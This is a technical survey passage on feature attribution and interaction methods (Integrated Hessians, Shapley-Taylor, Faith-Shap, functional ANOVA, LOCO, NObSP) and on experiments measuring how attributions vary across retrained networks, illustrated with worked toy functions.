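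Butler and colleagues generalise this construction. They treat attribution as an operator, a rule that turns one function into another, and apply it any number of times. Summing over the last index recovers the attributions of the next lower order, and completeness holds at every order. For f, the self-effect of x₂ is 1 after one application, 0.5 after two and 0.25 after three, so it approaches the correct main effect of zero as the order rises. Third-order attributions can also distinguish a product of three features from a sum of pairwise products. Butler and colleagues tested this with a model fitted to 500 noisy samples from a known function of eight features, and recovered the function's interacting pairs and triples.

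Integrated Hessians can also differ greatly between models that agree on all the data. For example, x₁x₂ and x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ are equal whenever both features are 0 or 1. But at (1, 1), the pair's score is 0.5 for the first model and only 0.02 for the second, where x₁ has a self-effect of 0.98. The Shapley-Taylor index gives the pair the full output of 1 in both models because it uses only the outputs at combinations of input and baseline values. If two models' outputs differ by at most ε at all these combinations, their Shapley-Taylor pair scores differ by at most 4ε.

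ReLU networks pose another problem for Integrated Hessians, since their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace each ReLU with a softplus, without retraining. This lets the method detect interactions but weakens implementation invariance. For example, ReLU(x) and ½ReLU(2x) are the same function, but their softplus versions smooth the corner at zero differently. A sharper softplus reduces the difference but needs more integration steps.

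Janizek and colleagues used Integrated Hessians to compare two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A transformer correctly classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A simpler network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and most of its interactions were negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

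### What each index gives up

*Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several indices by their axioms. The older Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values as its single-feature scores but does not satisfy completeness. For f, the single-feature scores are (1, 1, 1) and the pair x₂ and x₃ gets 2, so the total is 5. The Shapley-Taylor index satisfies completeness and another axiom, interaction distribution, but its single-feature scores are no longer Shapley values. *Technical Note* (2020) explains that interaction distribution requires a pure interaction among many features to add nothing to the scores of smaller sets, except sets of the largest size computed.

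*Faith-Shap* proposes an index made up of the scores that best reproduce v. These scores come from fitting a polynomial with single-feature and pair terms to the values of all feature sets, much as Kernel SHAP fits single-feature terms. The values of f have exactly this form, so the fit is perfect and the scores match those of Shapley-Taylor.

The two indices differ when three features interact but scores are computed only up to pairs. For the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair ⅓ and each single feature 0, while Faith-Shap gives each pair ½ and each single feature −1/6. Both sets of scores add up to 1. Faith-Shap violates interaction distribution in exchange for a closer fit to v on partial sets of features. No feature lowers the output here, so the negative scores describe the fitted polynomial better than they describe the model. Dividing a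 three-way interaction among pairs is ambiguous in the same way as dividing a pairwise interaction among single features.

| Method, applied to f | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Pair x₂, x₃ | Total | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | Interaction distribution |
| Shapley interaction index | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Completeness |
| Shapley-Taylor | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Shapley values for single features |
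| Faith-Shap | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Interaction distribution, for larger sets |

The functions g and h = x₁ + 2x₂ have no interactions, so all four methods give every pair a score of zero and leave the single-feature scores at (1, 1, 1) for g and (1, 2, 0) for h. Separate pair scores therefore distinguish f from g, but they do not make the scores of equally accurate models more similar. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet, 2024) tests such methods on formal languages to compare how well they recover known structure.

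### Too many combinations

Fumagalli and colleagues note that scores for all 2^d subsets of d features would be hard to interpret, even if computing them were feasible. Scoring only pairs helps, but 500 features still have 124,750 pairs. In a speed test on 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a rough approximation of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians scale better because graphics processors can compute the second derivatives in parallel.

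Sparse recovery avoids computing every score by assuming that only a few are large. Suppose we record each feature as z = 1 when it is on and z = −1 when it is off. Then f becomes

f = 1 + ½z₁ + ½z₂ + ½z₃ + ½z₂z₃

Only five of the eight coefficients are nonzero, and at (1, 1, 1) they equal the functional ANOVA parts for independent fair bits. With hundreds of features, the share of nonzero coefficients could be far smaller. If so, an algorithm can find the large coefficients and their values from a limited number of model runs by choosing which features to mask.

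SPEX, a method from 2025, identifies interactions between features using techniques from error-correcting codes. Its developers report that it handles inputs of about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods, and that it reproduces language models' outputs on masked text up to 20% better than single-feature methods. ProxySPEX, also from 2025, first fits decision trees to the masked outputs and then extracts the interactions from the trees. Its developers report a similar advantage over single-feature methods with about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX.

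ProxySPEX assumes that when a set of features has a large interaction, its subsets usually have large effects too. Whether this is true can depend on the reference point. In the formula above, z₂ and z₃ have individual effects as well as the interaction z₂z₃, but when measured from a zero baseline, only the interaction remains. These accuracy figures measure how well a method predicts one model's response to masking, so a high score doesn't imply that another model trained on the same data would have the same interactions.

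### Scoring groups as a whole

Archipelago, a method from *How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020), also avoids splitting an interaction by giving one score to the whole group of features involved. A group's score is the change in output when its features take their actual values and all others stay at the baseline. For f, x₁ gets 1 and the group {x₂, x₃} gets 2.

To find the groups, Archipelago computes the second difference for each pair twice, once with all other features at their actual values and once with all others at the baseline. It then merges pairs that share a feature. The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of features. Using just these two settings assumes that no important interaction appears only when the other features are a particular mix of actual and baseline values.

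Tsang and colleagues propose an axiom called set attribution. If a model is a sum of parts that use separate sets of features, and each part is zero at the baseline, then each set should receive the value of its part. They show that Integrated Hessians and the Shapley-Taylor index both violate this axiom. For f, Integrated Hessians give the pair 1 instead of 2. If "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score by 1 but together lower it by only 1.5, the Shapley-Taylor index for the pair is −1.5 + 1 + 1 = 0.5, while Archipelago gives the pair −1.5.

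Tsang and colleagues consider a positive score for two negative words uninterpretable. The score is correct as a measure of interaction, because the second word lowers the prediction by less than it would alone. But a user who wants to know how the phrase changed the prediction needs its total effect, −1.5. Archipelago satisfies completeness over separate groups of features, but its scores don't show what happens inside each group.

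Sivill and Flach's method, Shapley Sets, also scores groups of features. They prove that each score equals the Shapley value when every group counts as a single participant. Their search starts by testing one feature for interactions with all the others at once. If it finds none, it rules them all out; otherwise, it halves the set and tests each half. The running time grows only slightly faster than the number of features. A single test can miss interactions that cancel, such as those in x₁x₂ − x₁x₃ when all three features change from 0 to 1, so the result can depend on which inputs the algorithm samples.

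Grouping becomes uninformative if too many features interact. For the function x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄, both methods would put all four features in one group, whose score is the whole change in output. In a deep network, most features may interact at least slightly, so the groups would depend on how weak an interaction must be for the user to ignore it.

If switches x₂ and x₃ are wired together, scoring them as a group can remove the disagreement among f, g and h. Turning both on while x₁ stays off raises the output by 2 in all three models, because both settings occur in the data. But Archipelago would group the switches only in f, since g and h contain no interaction.

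Shapley Sets can also group features based on their dependence in the data. This version averages the model's output over cases that share the values of the features it keeps. If x₂ is on, x₃ must be on too, so learning x₃ adds no information. The algorithm treats this redundancy as an interaction and groups x₂ and x₃ in every model. If x₁ is independent of this pair and all three features are on half the time, x₁ gets ½ and the pair gets 1 in f, g and h. x₂ and x₃ get no separate scores, and in h the group includes x₃ even though h doesn't use it.

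## Correlated features and the limits proved for every method

Shapley Sets can give f, g and h the same attributions by scoring x₂ and x₃, the switches that are wired together, as a group. A method that scores them separately needs a rule for what happens when one switch changes without the other, which never occurs in the data.

### Two ways to fill in an absent feature

Suppose a model computes h = x₁ + 2x₂. Each feature is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and a third feature, x₃, is a copy of x₂. We keep x₂ = 1 and treat x₃ as absent. Marginal removal takes the value of x₃ from a random row of the data, so half the time it combines x₂ = 1 with x₃ = 0, an input that never occurs. Conditional removal uses only rows that match the features we keep, so x₃ is always 1.

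The Shapley values at (1, 1, 1) are as follows.

| Model | Marginal removal | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃ | (½, ½, ½) | (½, ½, ½) |
| g = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | (½, ½, ½) | (½, ½, ½) |
| h = x₁ + 2x₂ | (½, 1, 0) | (½, ½, ½) |

(With independent fair bits, f had (½, ¾, ¾). Here all absent features come from the same row, so x₂ and x₃ still match when both are absent.)

Conditional removal gives x₃ half a unit in h, although h doesn't use it. Learning that x₃ = 1 reveals that x₂ = 1, which raises the expected output of h from its average of 1.5 to 2.5. Learning x₂ first has the same effect, so whichever feature is learned first gets the whole unit, and each gets half a unit on average.

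The argument for marginal removal is that it describes the model. Changing x₃ never changes the output of h, so x₃ should get no credit. Suppose x₃ is a loan applicant's gender and x₂ is another feature that matches it exactly. An auditor needs marginal removal to find out whether the model takes gender as an input, but would learn more from conditional removal about whether the model's scores carry information about gender.

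Conditional removal has the advantage of using the model's outputs only at inputs that occur, so two models that agree on all such inputs get the same attributions, and models that nearly agree there get similar ones. Marginal removal doesn't guarantee this, because it also uses mixed inputs like (1, 1, 0). In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) choose conditional removal because they want to learn about the process that generated the data, and they consider marginal sampling unsuitable for that.

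Conditional removal is harder to carry out. With 30 features, the data may contain no rows that match the 15 we want to keep, so we have to estimate the missing values with another model, whose errors affect the attributions.

No method can satisfy completeness, give zero to features the model doesn't use, and give the same attributions to models that agree on all the data. For example, the models 2x₂ and 2x₃ always agree when the switches are wired together, so such a method would have to give them the same attributions. It would also have to give zero to x₃ in the first model and to x₂ in the second, because those features aren't used. Both features would then get zero in both models, but completeness requires their attributions to sum to 2 when measured from a zero baseline.

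### Why the simple functional ANOVA breaks

The formula for independent features takes averages and subtracts the lower-order parts. If we apply it to h with conditional averages, the constant is 1.5 and the main effects at (1, 1, 1) are ½, 1 and 1. These add up to 4, but the output is 3, so the formula adds an interaction of −1 between x₂ and x₃, although h has no interactions. The variances of the parts sum to 3.25, so they no longer add up to the output's variance of 1.25.

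Marginal averages give sensible parts for h. But for g, the variances of the three main effects sum to only 0.75, because the effects of x₂ and x₃ rise and fall together.

Generalised functional ANOVA replaces the formula with a requirement called hierarchical orthogonality. The parts must add up to the model's output, and each part must satisfy

E[f_S(X_S) · q(X_T)] = 0

for every smaller set T contained in S and every function q of the features in T. An interaction between x₂ and x₃ thus cannot contain anything that a function of x₂ alone or x₃ alone could help predict. Main effects of different features may still be correlated with each other. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, trace this principle to work by Stone in 1994, which Hooker recast in 2007 as an optimisation problem.

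Suppose x₂ and x₃ now match in only a fraction q of the rows, with each still on half the time. For any q strictly between 0 and 1, the main effects at (1, 1, 1) are (½, ½, ½) for f and g and (½, 1, 0) for h. The interaction in f is 1 − q, which equals ½ when the switches are independent, as before, and shrinks towards zero as they become copies of each other.

When q = 1, the answer is no longer unique, because 2x₂, x₂ + x₃ and 2x₃ are the same function on the data and all three meet the requirement. Even when q is slightly below 1, nearly identical functions can have quite different main effects. At q = 0.99, g and h differ by one unit in only 1% of the rows, but the main effect of x₂ is ½ in g and 1 in h.

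### Exact formulas and their assumptions

Until recently, there was no general explicit formula for these parts. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) gives one for features with a finite number of categories. It builds each part from functions that equal +1, −1 or 0 divided by the probability of the values involved. Averaging multiplies by that probability, leaving +1s and −1s that cancel. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the weight of each function.

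The paper presents the result as valid for any dependence between features, but the cancellation works only if every combination of the relevant categories occurs. For the wired switches, the function for the pair x₂, x₃ equals 2 at both combinations that occur, so its average is 2 instead of 0 and hierarchical orthogonality fails. The main effects don't have this problem. The paper does say that its decomposition is unique only if every combination has positive probability.

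If some combinations are missing, the algorithm adds functions in a fixed order, starting with single features, and skips any that the earlier ones can reproduce. With x₂ listed before x₃, it skips x₃, and f, g and h all get (½, 1, 0). Swapping the two columns gives (½, 0, 1). In one of the paper's tests, X₃ was a copy of X₂ and the target was the sign of X₁ − X₂ + 0.5X₃. The decomposition left out X₃, although the target's formula includes it. The paper acknowledges that such choices are arbitrary and argues that any additive decomposition faces the same problem on such data.

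The fit depends heavily on the task. Main effects alone reproduced a mushroom classifier almost perfectly (R² ≈ 1) in 0.3 seconds. They explained 45% of the variance in a model's outputs for the game Connect-4 and 0.3% for poker hands, whose value depends on combinations of cards. For a network that classified black-and-white handwritten digits, R² rose from 0.54 with main effects to 0.86 with 10,000 functions, which took 15 minutes.

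The framework for continuous features divides polynomials by probability densities in a similar way. Its decomposition provably exists, is unique and is stable if every feature has a bounded range and the joint density has a positive lower bound throughout the box formed by those ranges. The density condition rules out features that are exact copies of each other and impossible combinations of values, such as more years of work experience than years of age.

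In tests on six datasets with up to four types of model, main effects and at most pairwise interactions reproduced the models' outputs with an R² of 0.85 to 1.00. A high R² shows that the parts add up to the output, but each part could still be wrong. For nearly wired switches, the parts of g would reproduce h almost perfectly. The method also has to estimate the densities from data, and Ferrere and colleagues leave the statistical theory of that step to future work.

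### Derivatives that stay near the data

Accumulated local effects, a method from Apley and Zhu, uses slopes without moving far from real inputs. For each value z of a feature, it averages the model's slope over the inputs at which that feature equals z. It then adds up these averages from the lowest value to x:

ALEⱼ(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xⱼ | Xⱼ = z] dz

*SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the user divides the feature's range into intervals. For each row in an interval, the user moves the feature from one end of the interval to the other and keeps the remaining features at their real values. The average change in output is the effect for that interval. The method also works for decision trees because it relies on differences in output.

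Suppose x₂ and x₃ are always equal and range from 0 to 1. In h, the accumulated effects over the full range are 2 for x₂ and 0 for x₃, so x₃, which h doesn't use, gets no credit. In g, they are 1 and 1. The models agree whenever x₂ and x₃ are equal, but their effects differ because each slope measures the effect of changing one feature while the other stays fixed. Short steps keep the inputs close to the data, but in this example they still leave it slightly.

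SAILS uses the same local effects to study interactions. If the effect of x₂ varies between rows with the same value of x₂, some other feature must interact with x₂. This happens in f but not in g or h. SAILS fits an additive model to the local effects in each interval to find which features explain the variation and what form the interaction takes. Heiß and colleagues report that strong correlations limit the method. When x₂ and x₃ move together, x₃ hardly varies within an interval of x₂, so the local effects there show almost no variation for SAILS to detect.

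### Separating interactions from dependence in predictive power

Correlation also complicates scores that measure how much a feature helps to predict the outcome. A common one, leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), retrains the model without a feature and records the loss of predictive power. If the outcome is x₁ + 2x₂, its variance is 1.25. Either of the wired switches alone can explain 1 unit of this variance, but dropping one loses nothing because the other replaces it, so both get a LOCO score of zero.

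König and colleagues split the LOCO score into three terms:

LOCO = standalone power + interaction surplus − dependence

The standalone power is the variance the feature explains by itself. The interaction surplus is the variance left unexplained by the best model in which the feature and the remaining features contribute separately. The dependence term covers the overlap and correlation between the two contributions. For x₂ in the example, the terms are 1, 0 and 1.

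In one example, a model predicts exam points by adding 4 for doing homework and 4 for studying at least ten hours. Half the students do each, and 75% do both or neither. The predictions have a variance of 12, and each habit alone explains 9 of it. The LOCO score of each habit, which is the explained variance lost by leaving it out, is therefore 12 − 9 = 3. This equals the 9 that the habit explains alone, plus 0 for interaction, minus 6 for the dependence between the two habits.

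Dependence can also make a feature more useful when combined with another. In another example, homework is worth 4 points and a review session 2, but students who did the homework tend to skip the session. On average, students who attended score the same as those who didn't, so attendance alone explains none of the variance in scores. Once we also know who did the homework, attendance explains 0.75 units of variance.

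An example from König and colleagues shows why the extra model is necessary. In two data-generating processes, each of two features alone explains half the variance and both together explain all of it. The features in the first process are independent and don't interact, while those in the second have both a correlation and an interaction, with effects that cancel. No score calculated only from the predictive power of feature subsets, including Shapley-based scores, can distinguish the two processes.

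On a dataset of 6,496 wines, citric acidity was among the best single predictors of quality, but its LOCO score was close to zero because other features, mainly volatile acidity, could replace it. Residual sugar had one of the highest scores but predicted little on its own. Sugar raises a wine's density, and the two have opposite associations with quality, so their effects cancel unless the model has both.

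These scores describe the best possible predictor, which the data distribution determines, so they don't depend on which of several equally good models someone trains. But they don't show which of the wired switches a particular model uses.

### Oblique projections inside a network

*NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, September 2026) looks for each feature's contribution in a network's internal activity. The method starts by making two altered copies of the dataset for each feature, one in which only that feature keeps its values and all others are set to their averages, and one in which only that feature is set to its average.

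The method runs both copies through the network up to the second-to-last layer. The final layer is linear, so the prediction is a weighted sum of the second-to-last layer's activations plus a constant. Over a dataset of N rows, each unit's activations form a list of N numbers, which the method centres at zero. The lists from the first copy define the patterns the feature can produce alone, and the lists from the second define the patterns the other features can produce without it.

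NObSP then extracts the part of the predictions that belongs to the feature and that the others cannot produce. Suppose the feature's pattern is a = (1, 0), the others' pattern is b = (1, 1), and the predictions are (3, 1), which equals 2a + b. An ordinary perpendicular projection onto a gives 3a, because it also counts the part of b that points in the same direction. An oblique projection moves parallel to b instead and gives 2a. In general, the projector is

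P = A(AᵀQA)†AᵀQ

where the columns of A are the feature's patterns, Q removes everything the other patterns can reproduce, and † denotes a generalised inverse. The same result comes from ordinary regressions, which are much cheaper for large datasets.

This gives a curve for each feature that shows how its contribution changes with its value. The remainder is the interaction residual.

The main test used data from a known function, |x₁| + x₂³ + exp(x₃) + sin(2x₄), with a little noise and a fifth feature that had no effect. Caicedo and colleagues trained networks from three random seeds and compared the attributions with the true curves.

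| Method | Match with true curves (R²) | Average credit to unused feature | Match with network output (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NObSP | 0.989 | 0.009 | 0.975 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.966 | 0.014 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.922 | 0.022 | 1.000 |

NObSP came closest to the function that generated the data, but the other two methods accounted for all of the network's output. For a perfectly additive network, exact Shapley values and integrated gradients would be identical given the same baseline. Some of the gap between them and NObSP may therefore come from small interactions that the network learned by mistake, which NObSP puts in the residual. Separating out these interactions is more useful for recovering the original function than for understanding what the network does. The true function has no interactions, and the paper doesn't report whether the features were correlated, so this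 is a weak test of whether oblique projections solve the problem they are meant to solve.

On nine real datasets, Caicedo and colleagues compared each feature's average attribution with the change in output when they set that feature to its baseline. Integrated gradients scored best or tied for best on all nine. On a credit dataset, the correlation was 0.96 for integrated gradients and 0.76 for NObSP. Caicedo and colleagues developed NObSP and ran all these tests themselves. They had submitted the paper to a journal, but it had not yet been published there.

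NObSP also needs a baseline, usually the average, which is a value that a switch never takes. NObSP's uniqueness proof assumes that a feature's patterns do not overlap with those of the other features, and copied features can violate this assumption. Suppose a network computes g with a separate hidden unit for each feature, and all the units are always active. If x₃ is a copy of x₂, the other features can reproduce everything x₂ does, so Q removes it and x₂ gets zero. x₃ also gets zero, and their whole joint effect ends up in the interaction residual, although g has no interaction.

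Suppose another network computes g with a single hidden unit, x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Without x₂, that unit produces only the pattern x₁ + x₃, which cannot reproduce x₂ alone. Both switches then get ½ at (1, 1, 1). The two networks compute the same function but get different attributions, so NObSP violates implementation invariance.

### The impossibility theorem

Some limits remain even when features are independent. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) ask whether a user can infer from an attribution how a model responds to changes near the input. They treat this as a test between two hypotheses, such as "raising this feature raises the output" and "raising it lowers the output". They prove that for any method satisfying completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, this test can do no better than random guessing in the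 worst case. The theorem requires a moderately rich class of possible models, a condition neural networks easily meet.

Suppose a model has one feature, x, and its output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1. Completeness then forces the attribution to be 1. But the model could have any slope between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, as long as it bends elsewhere to pass through zero at the baseline. Lowering x from 1 to 0.9 changes the output to 0.5 if that slope is 5, and to 1.5 if it is −5. The attribution is the same either way, so it doesn't determine whether a small decrease in x lowers or raises the output.

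Suppose the user answers "rising" with probability p after seeing an attribution of 1. The answer is right with probability p for the rising model and 1 − p for the falling one. These two probabilities sum to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and guessed. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, integrated gradients and Shapley values compute each feature's attribution from its own function alone, so the same ambiguity applies to every feature.

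Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to two tasks. The first is algorithmic recourse, where a rejected loan applicant wants to know which change would improve the decision. A positive attribution for income doesn't guarantee that a higher income would help. The second is finding spurious features, which affect the output but shouldn't. In the example, c could be zero, so even a large attribution doesn't show that a small change to the feature would affect the output.

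The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which violates completeness. In the example, the gradient is c, which correctly predicts the effect of any change up to 0.1 but fails for larger changes. With c = 5, it predicts that moving the feature to 0 would lower the output by 5, but the real drop is 1. To answer a specific question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed inputs, which can work better than more complicated attribution methods. Here, one extra run at 0.9 would distinguish the two models.

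The theorem concerns worst cases and doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like this. If a model's slope changes only slightly, attributions carry local information. For one feature, the attribution divided by the distance from the baseline is the average slope between the baseline and the input. If the slope changes by at most K per unit, the slope at the input differs from this average by at most K times half the distance. With K = 0.5 in the example, the slope would lie between 0.75 and 1.25, so the user could be sure the output was rising. But a user rarely knows such a bound for a deep network, and for ReLU networks no finite K exists in general.

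One can also object that completeness was meant for measuring contributions, not sensitivity. This is a good defence of integrated gradients and Shapley values as ways to divide up an output, but it doesn't justify using them to choose which feature to change.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extended the criticism to gradients. The paper defines an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a slope at one point barely restricts the function elsewhere. SHAP values are likewise uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Explanations can become informative when the user has reason to assume the model belongs to a simpler class.

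## Experiments that retrain the same network

The proofs and worked functions so far show what can happen, but not how often. To find out, researchers train the same network several times with the data and architecture fixed, changing only a detail that should not matter, such as the random seed for the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or the pattern of dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. Some experiments remove a single training example instead. Researchers then compute attributions for the same test inputs in every trained network and measure how well these agree. If the dataset is small, training can use every example at each step, as in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), so that only the initial weights and dropout are random. These experiments study variation within one class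 of models, which *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes from disagreement between classes.

### Measuring agreement

Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two attributions have in common. If two lists of five features share two members, the overlap is 0.4. Two random rankings of n features have an average overlap of k/n.

Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking:

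ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

where dᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones.

Rank correlation and top-k overlap can differ greatly for the same pair of networks. If one network ranks four features A, B, C, D and another ranks them B, A, C, D, the rank correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8 and the top-2 overlap is 1, but the top-1 overlap is 0. When A and B have almost equal attributions, the swap matters little, yet the top-1 overlap is still the lowest possible.

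### Plain gradients in 500 networks

Black and colleagues, who proved that models predicting identical labels can have almost any gradients, also tested how much the gradients of real networks differ. For each of five tabular datasets, they trained 500 networks with different initial weights and another 500 with a different training example left out each time. For each of two image datasets, they trained 200 of each kind. They compared plain gradients at the same test points for all 276 pairs among 24 randomly chosen networks (fewer for images). Accuracy barely varied between networks. On a dataset of Taiwanese credit defaults, for example, it averaged 82.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points.

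The table gives the average top-5 overlap for the tabular datasets. The first overlap column compares unrelated test points within one network.

| Dataset | Hidden layers | Different points, same network | Same point, different seeds | Same point, one example removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 3 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure | 3 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 2 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
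| Warfarin | 1 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Adult | 1 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

On German Credit, two networks trained from different seeds shared an average of 1.35 of their top five features for the same loan applicant, an overlap of 0.27. Random rankings of the dataset's 61 columns would give an overlap of 0.08. Two unrelated applicants in a single network had an overlap of 0.20, so changing the seed altered the explanation almost as much as changing the applicant. On Adult, which predicts from census data whether someone earns over $50,000, most of the explanation stayed the same when the seed changed.

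A high overlap across seeds is less impressive when unrelated points also share many top features. A linear model is the extreme case, because its gradient is the same everywhere and every input therefore has the same top five features. On Taiwanese Credit, the overlap is 0.55 between unrelated customers and 0.76 across seeds. The increase is just under half of the gap between 0.55 and perfect agreement, compared with 69% of the corresponding gap for Adult and 9% for German Credit.

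Removing one of about 700 training examples from German Credit, with the seed fixed, replaced half of the top five features on average. A small dataset makes this more likely but can't fully explain it, because Seizure had 7,950 training examples and the lowest overlap of all. The networks for the two least stable datasets were also the only ones with three hidden layers. This fits Balduzzi and colleagues' finding that gradients in untrained networks become more erratic with depth, although the datasets differ in many other ways.

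The encoding of the data also leaves some of the gradient undetermined. German Credit's 20 attributes become 61 columns because each category of an attribute gets its own column. Exactly one of an attribute's columns is on for each applicant, so the data contain no examples of all of them rising together. As with the wired switches x₂ and x₃, the slope in that direction can depend on the initial weights. Adult uses the same encoding and was much more stable, so the encoding alone doesn't explain the low overlap on German Credit.

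For images, the conclusion depends on the measure. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the top five pixels for the same picture overlapped by 0.26 across seeds, and those for unrelated pictures did not overlap at all. But the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two images, was lower for the same picture in two networks (0.25) than for different pictures in one network (0.50). To a viewer, a map might therefore look more like the same network's maps of other pictures than like another network's map of the same picture.

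Some of the disagreement may come from different predictions. The 24 networks did not all predict the same class for 57% of German Credit test applicants. On the other datasets, this happened for only 4% to 10% of test points, so differing predictions can't account for the low overlap on Seizure.

### Averaging over an ensemble

Black and colleagues found that agreement increases when each attribution is an average over several networks. To see why, suppose every gradient is the sum of a part that all the networks share and a part that depends on the seed. If the seed-dependent parts are unrelated, they partly cancel in the average. A correlation of r between single networks then becomes

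nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

between two ensembles of n networks each. The ordinary correlation between German Credit gradients was 0.28 across seeds, which would rise to 0.85 with 15 networks per ensemble. In the experiments, agreement rose with the number of networks, up to the largest ensembles of 20. Black and colleagues report that ensembling doubled agreement on key metrics on average.

The ensemble can also abstain when its members' votes are too close. At a 5% significance level, an ensemble of five always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would occur 6.25% of the time if each vote were a coin toss. Ensembles of 20 networks with different seeds abstained on 16.5% of German Credit applicants and on 1.4% to 3.6% of points in the other datasets. Whenever two ensembles both made a prediction for a point, the predictions matched. Abstention further increased the agreement between attributions,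 mainly on German Credit, where it removed many of the unstable cases.

For the wired switches, averaging over many seeds gives the model g = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ if the initial weights favour neither switch. This result is reproducible, but the equal split comes from the distribution of initial weights, not from the data. The average also does not show how much individual networks differ.

The averaged gradient exactly describes a model that averages its members' scores. It describes a majority vote less well, since a vote changes only in jumps and has zero gradient almost everywhere. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) advise reporting the spread of attributions along with their average, for example as the standard deviation or how often each feature appears among the top k.

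### Telling networks apart by their attributions

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested SHAP and integrated gradients with a more sensitive measure. They gave a logistic regression classifier the attributions from two trained models and had it learn which model each one came from. If M is the classifier's accuracy, the consistency of the two models is

C = 1 − 2|M − ½|

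Consistency is 1 when the classifier can only guess, with an accuracy of ½, and 0 when its accuracy is perfect. The final score is the average consistency over pairs of models.

One experiment used DenseNet-121, a standard image network, trained to detect edema (a build-up of fluid) in chest X-rays. Consistency was 0.33 for SHAP and 0.17 for integrated gradients, corresponding to classifier accuracies of about 83% and 92%. The two consistency scores are not quite comparable because the one for integrated gradients also reflects changes in data order. When only the seed changed, integrated gradients scored 0.20.

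On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, SHAP attributions from single networks had a consistency between 0 and 0.07, while those from support vector machines (SVMs) scored 0.94. An SVM is a classifier whose training problem has a single best solution, so training with a different seed gives almost the same model. The SVM result therefore serves as a control, showing that SHAP attributions stay almost indistinguishable when the models hardly differ.

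Consistency can be low even when the attributions differ little. Suppose one pixel's attribution is always 1.00 in one network and 1.01 in another, and the other pixels' attributions are identical. A classifier can tell the networks apart perfectly, so the consistency is 0, even if every pixel has the same rank in both. Small differences also add up over many pixels. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image has an average attribution that differs between the networks by a tenth of the attribution's standard deviation, and the attributions vary independently, the best linear classifier is 92% accurate and the consistency is 0.16.

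The measure can also miss large differences, because the classifier receives the attributions without the images. For example, one network's attributions might highlight the left lung for even-numbered patients and the right lung for odd-numbered patients, while another network's do the reverse. The attributions differ for every patient, but the classifier can't tell the two networks apart.

Watson and colleagues wanted a measure that detects small changes, but at least some of the differences were also visible in the maps. In the X-rays they displayed, SHAP values differed both in medically relevant areas, such as the lungs and heart, and in the background. Ensembles helped less here than in the experiments of Black and colleagues. An ensemble of three DenseNets had a consistency of 0.34, compared with 0.33 for single ones, and an ensemble of ten networks on MNIST reached 0.22. Averaging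 can bring two rankings much closer together and still leave a difference that a classifier can detect.

### Varying one source of randomness at a time

Apicella and colleagues measured the separate effects of the initial weights, data order and dropout pattern. They used three tabular datasets with small networks and two image datasets with ResNet-20, a network with skip connections. For each setting, they trained four pools of 100 networks. In each of the first three pools, only one of these factors varied, and in the fourth, all three did.

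Within each pool, they kept the networks whose accuracy was within 0.1 to 3 percentage points of the best, as an approximate Rashomon set. They compared two networks' attributions for an input only if both predicted the same class. This restriction matters most on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where at least two networks of similar accuracy gave different labels to up to about half of the test images.

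On the tabular datasets, the initial weights generally caused the most disagreement between attributions. Data order and dropout caused less, and varying everything at once gave results close to varying the initial weights alone. Changing the initial weights also usually produced the smallest Rashomon sets, because accuracy varied more, but the networks in those sets had the least similar attributions, so a larger set didn't imply less agreement.

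The sources of randomness differed less from one another on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that chance overlap may contribute, since the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values, while the top 10% of a table's features may contain only a handful. But random rankings overlap by about 10% on average in both cases, and having more features only makes the overlap less variable. Apicella and colleagues also suggest that image networks may learn similar basic visual features from any starting point, and they note that their design can't separate the effects of data and architecture.

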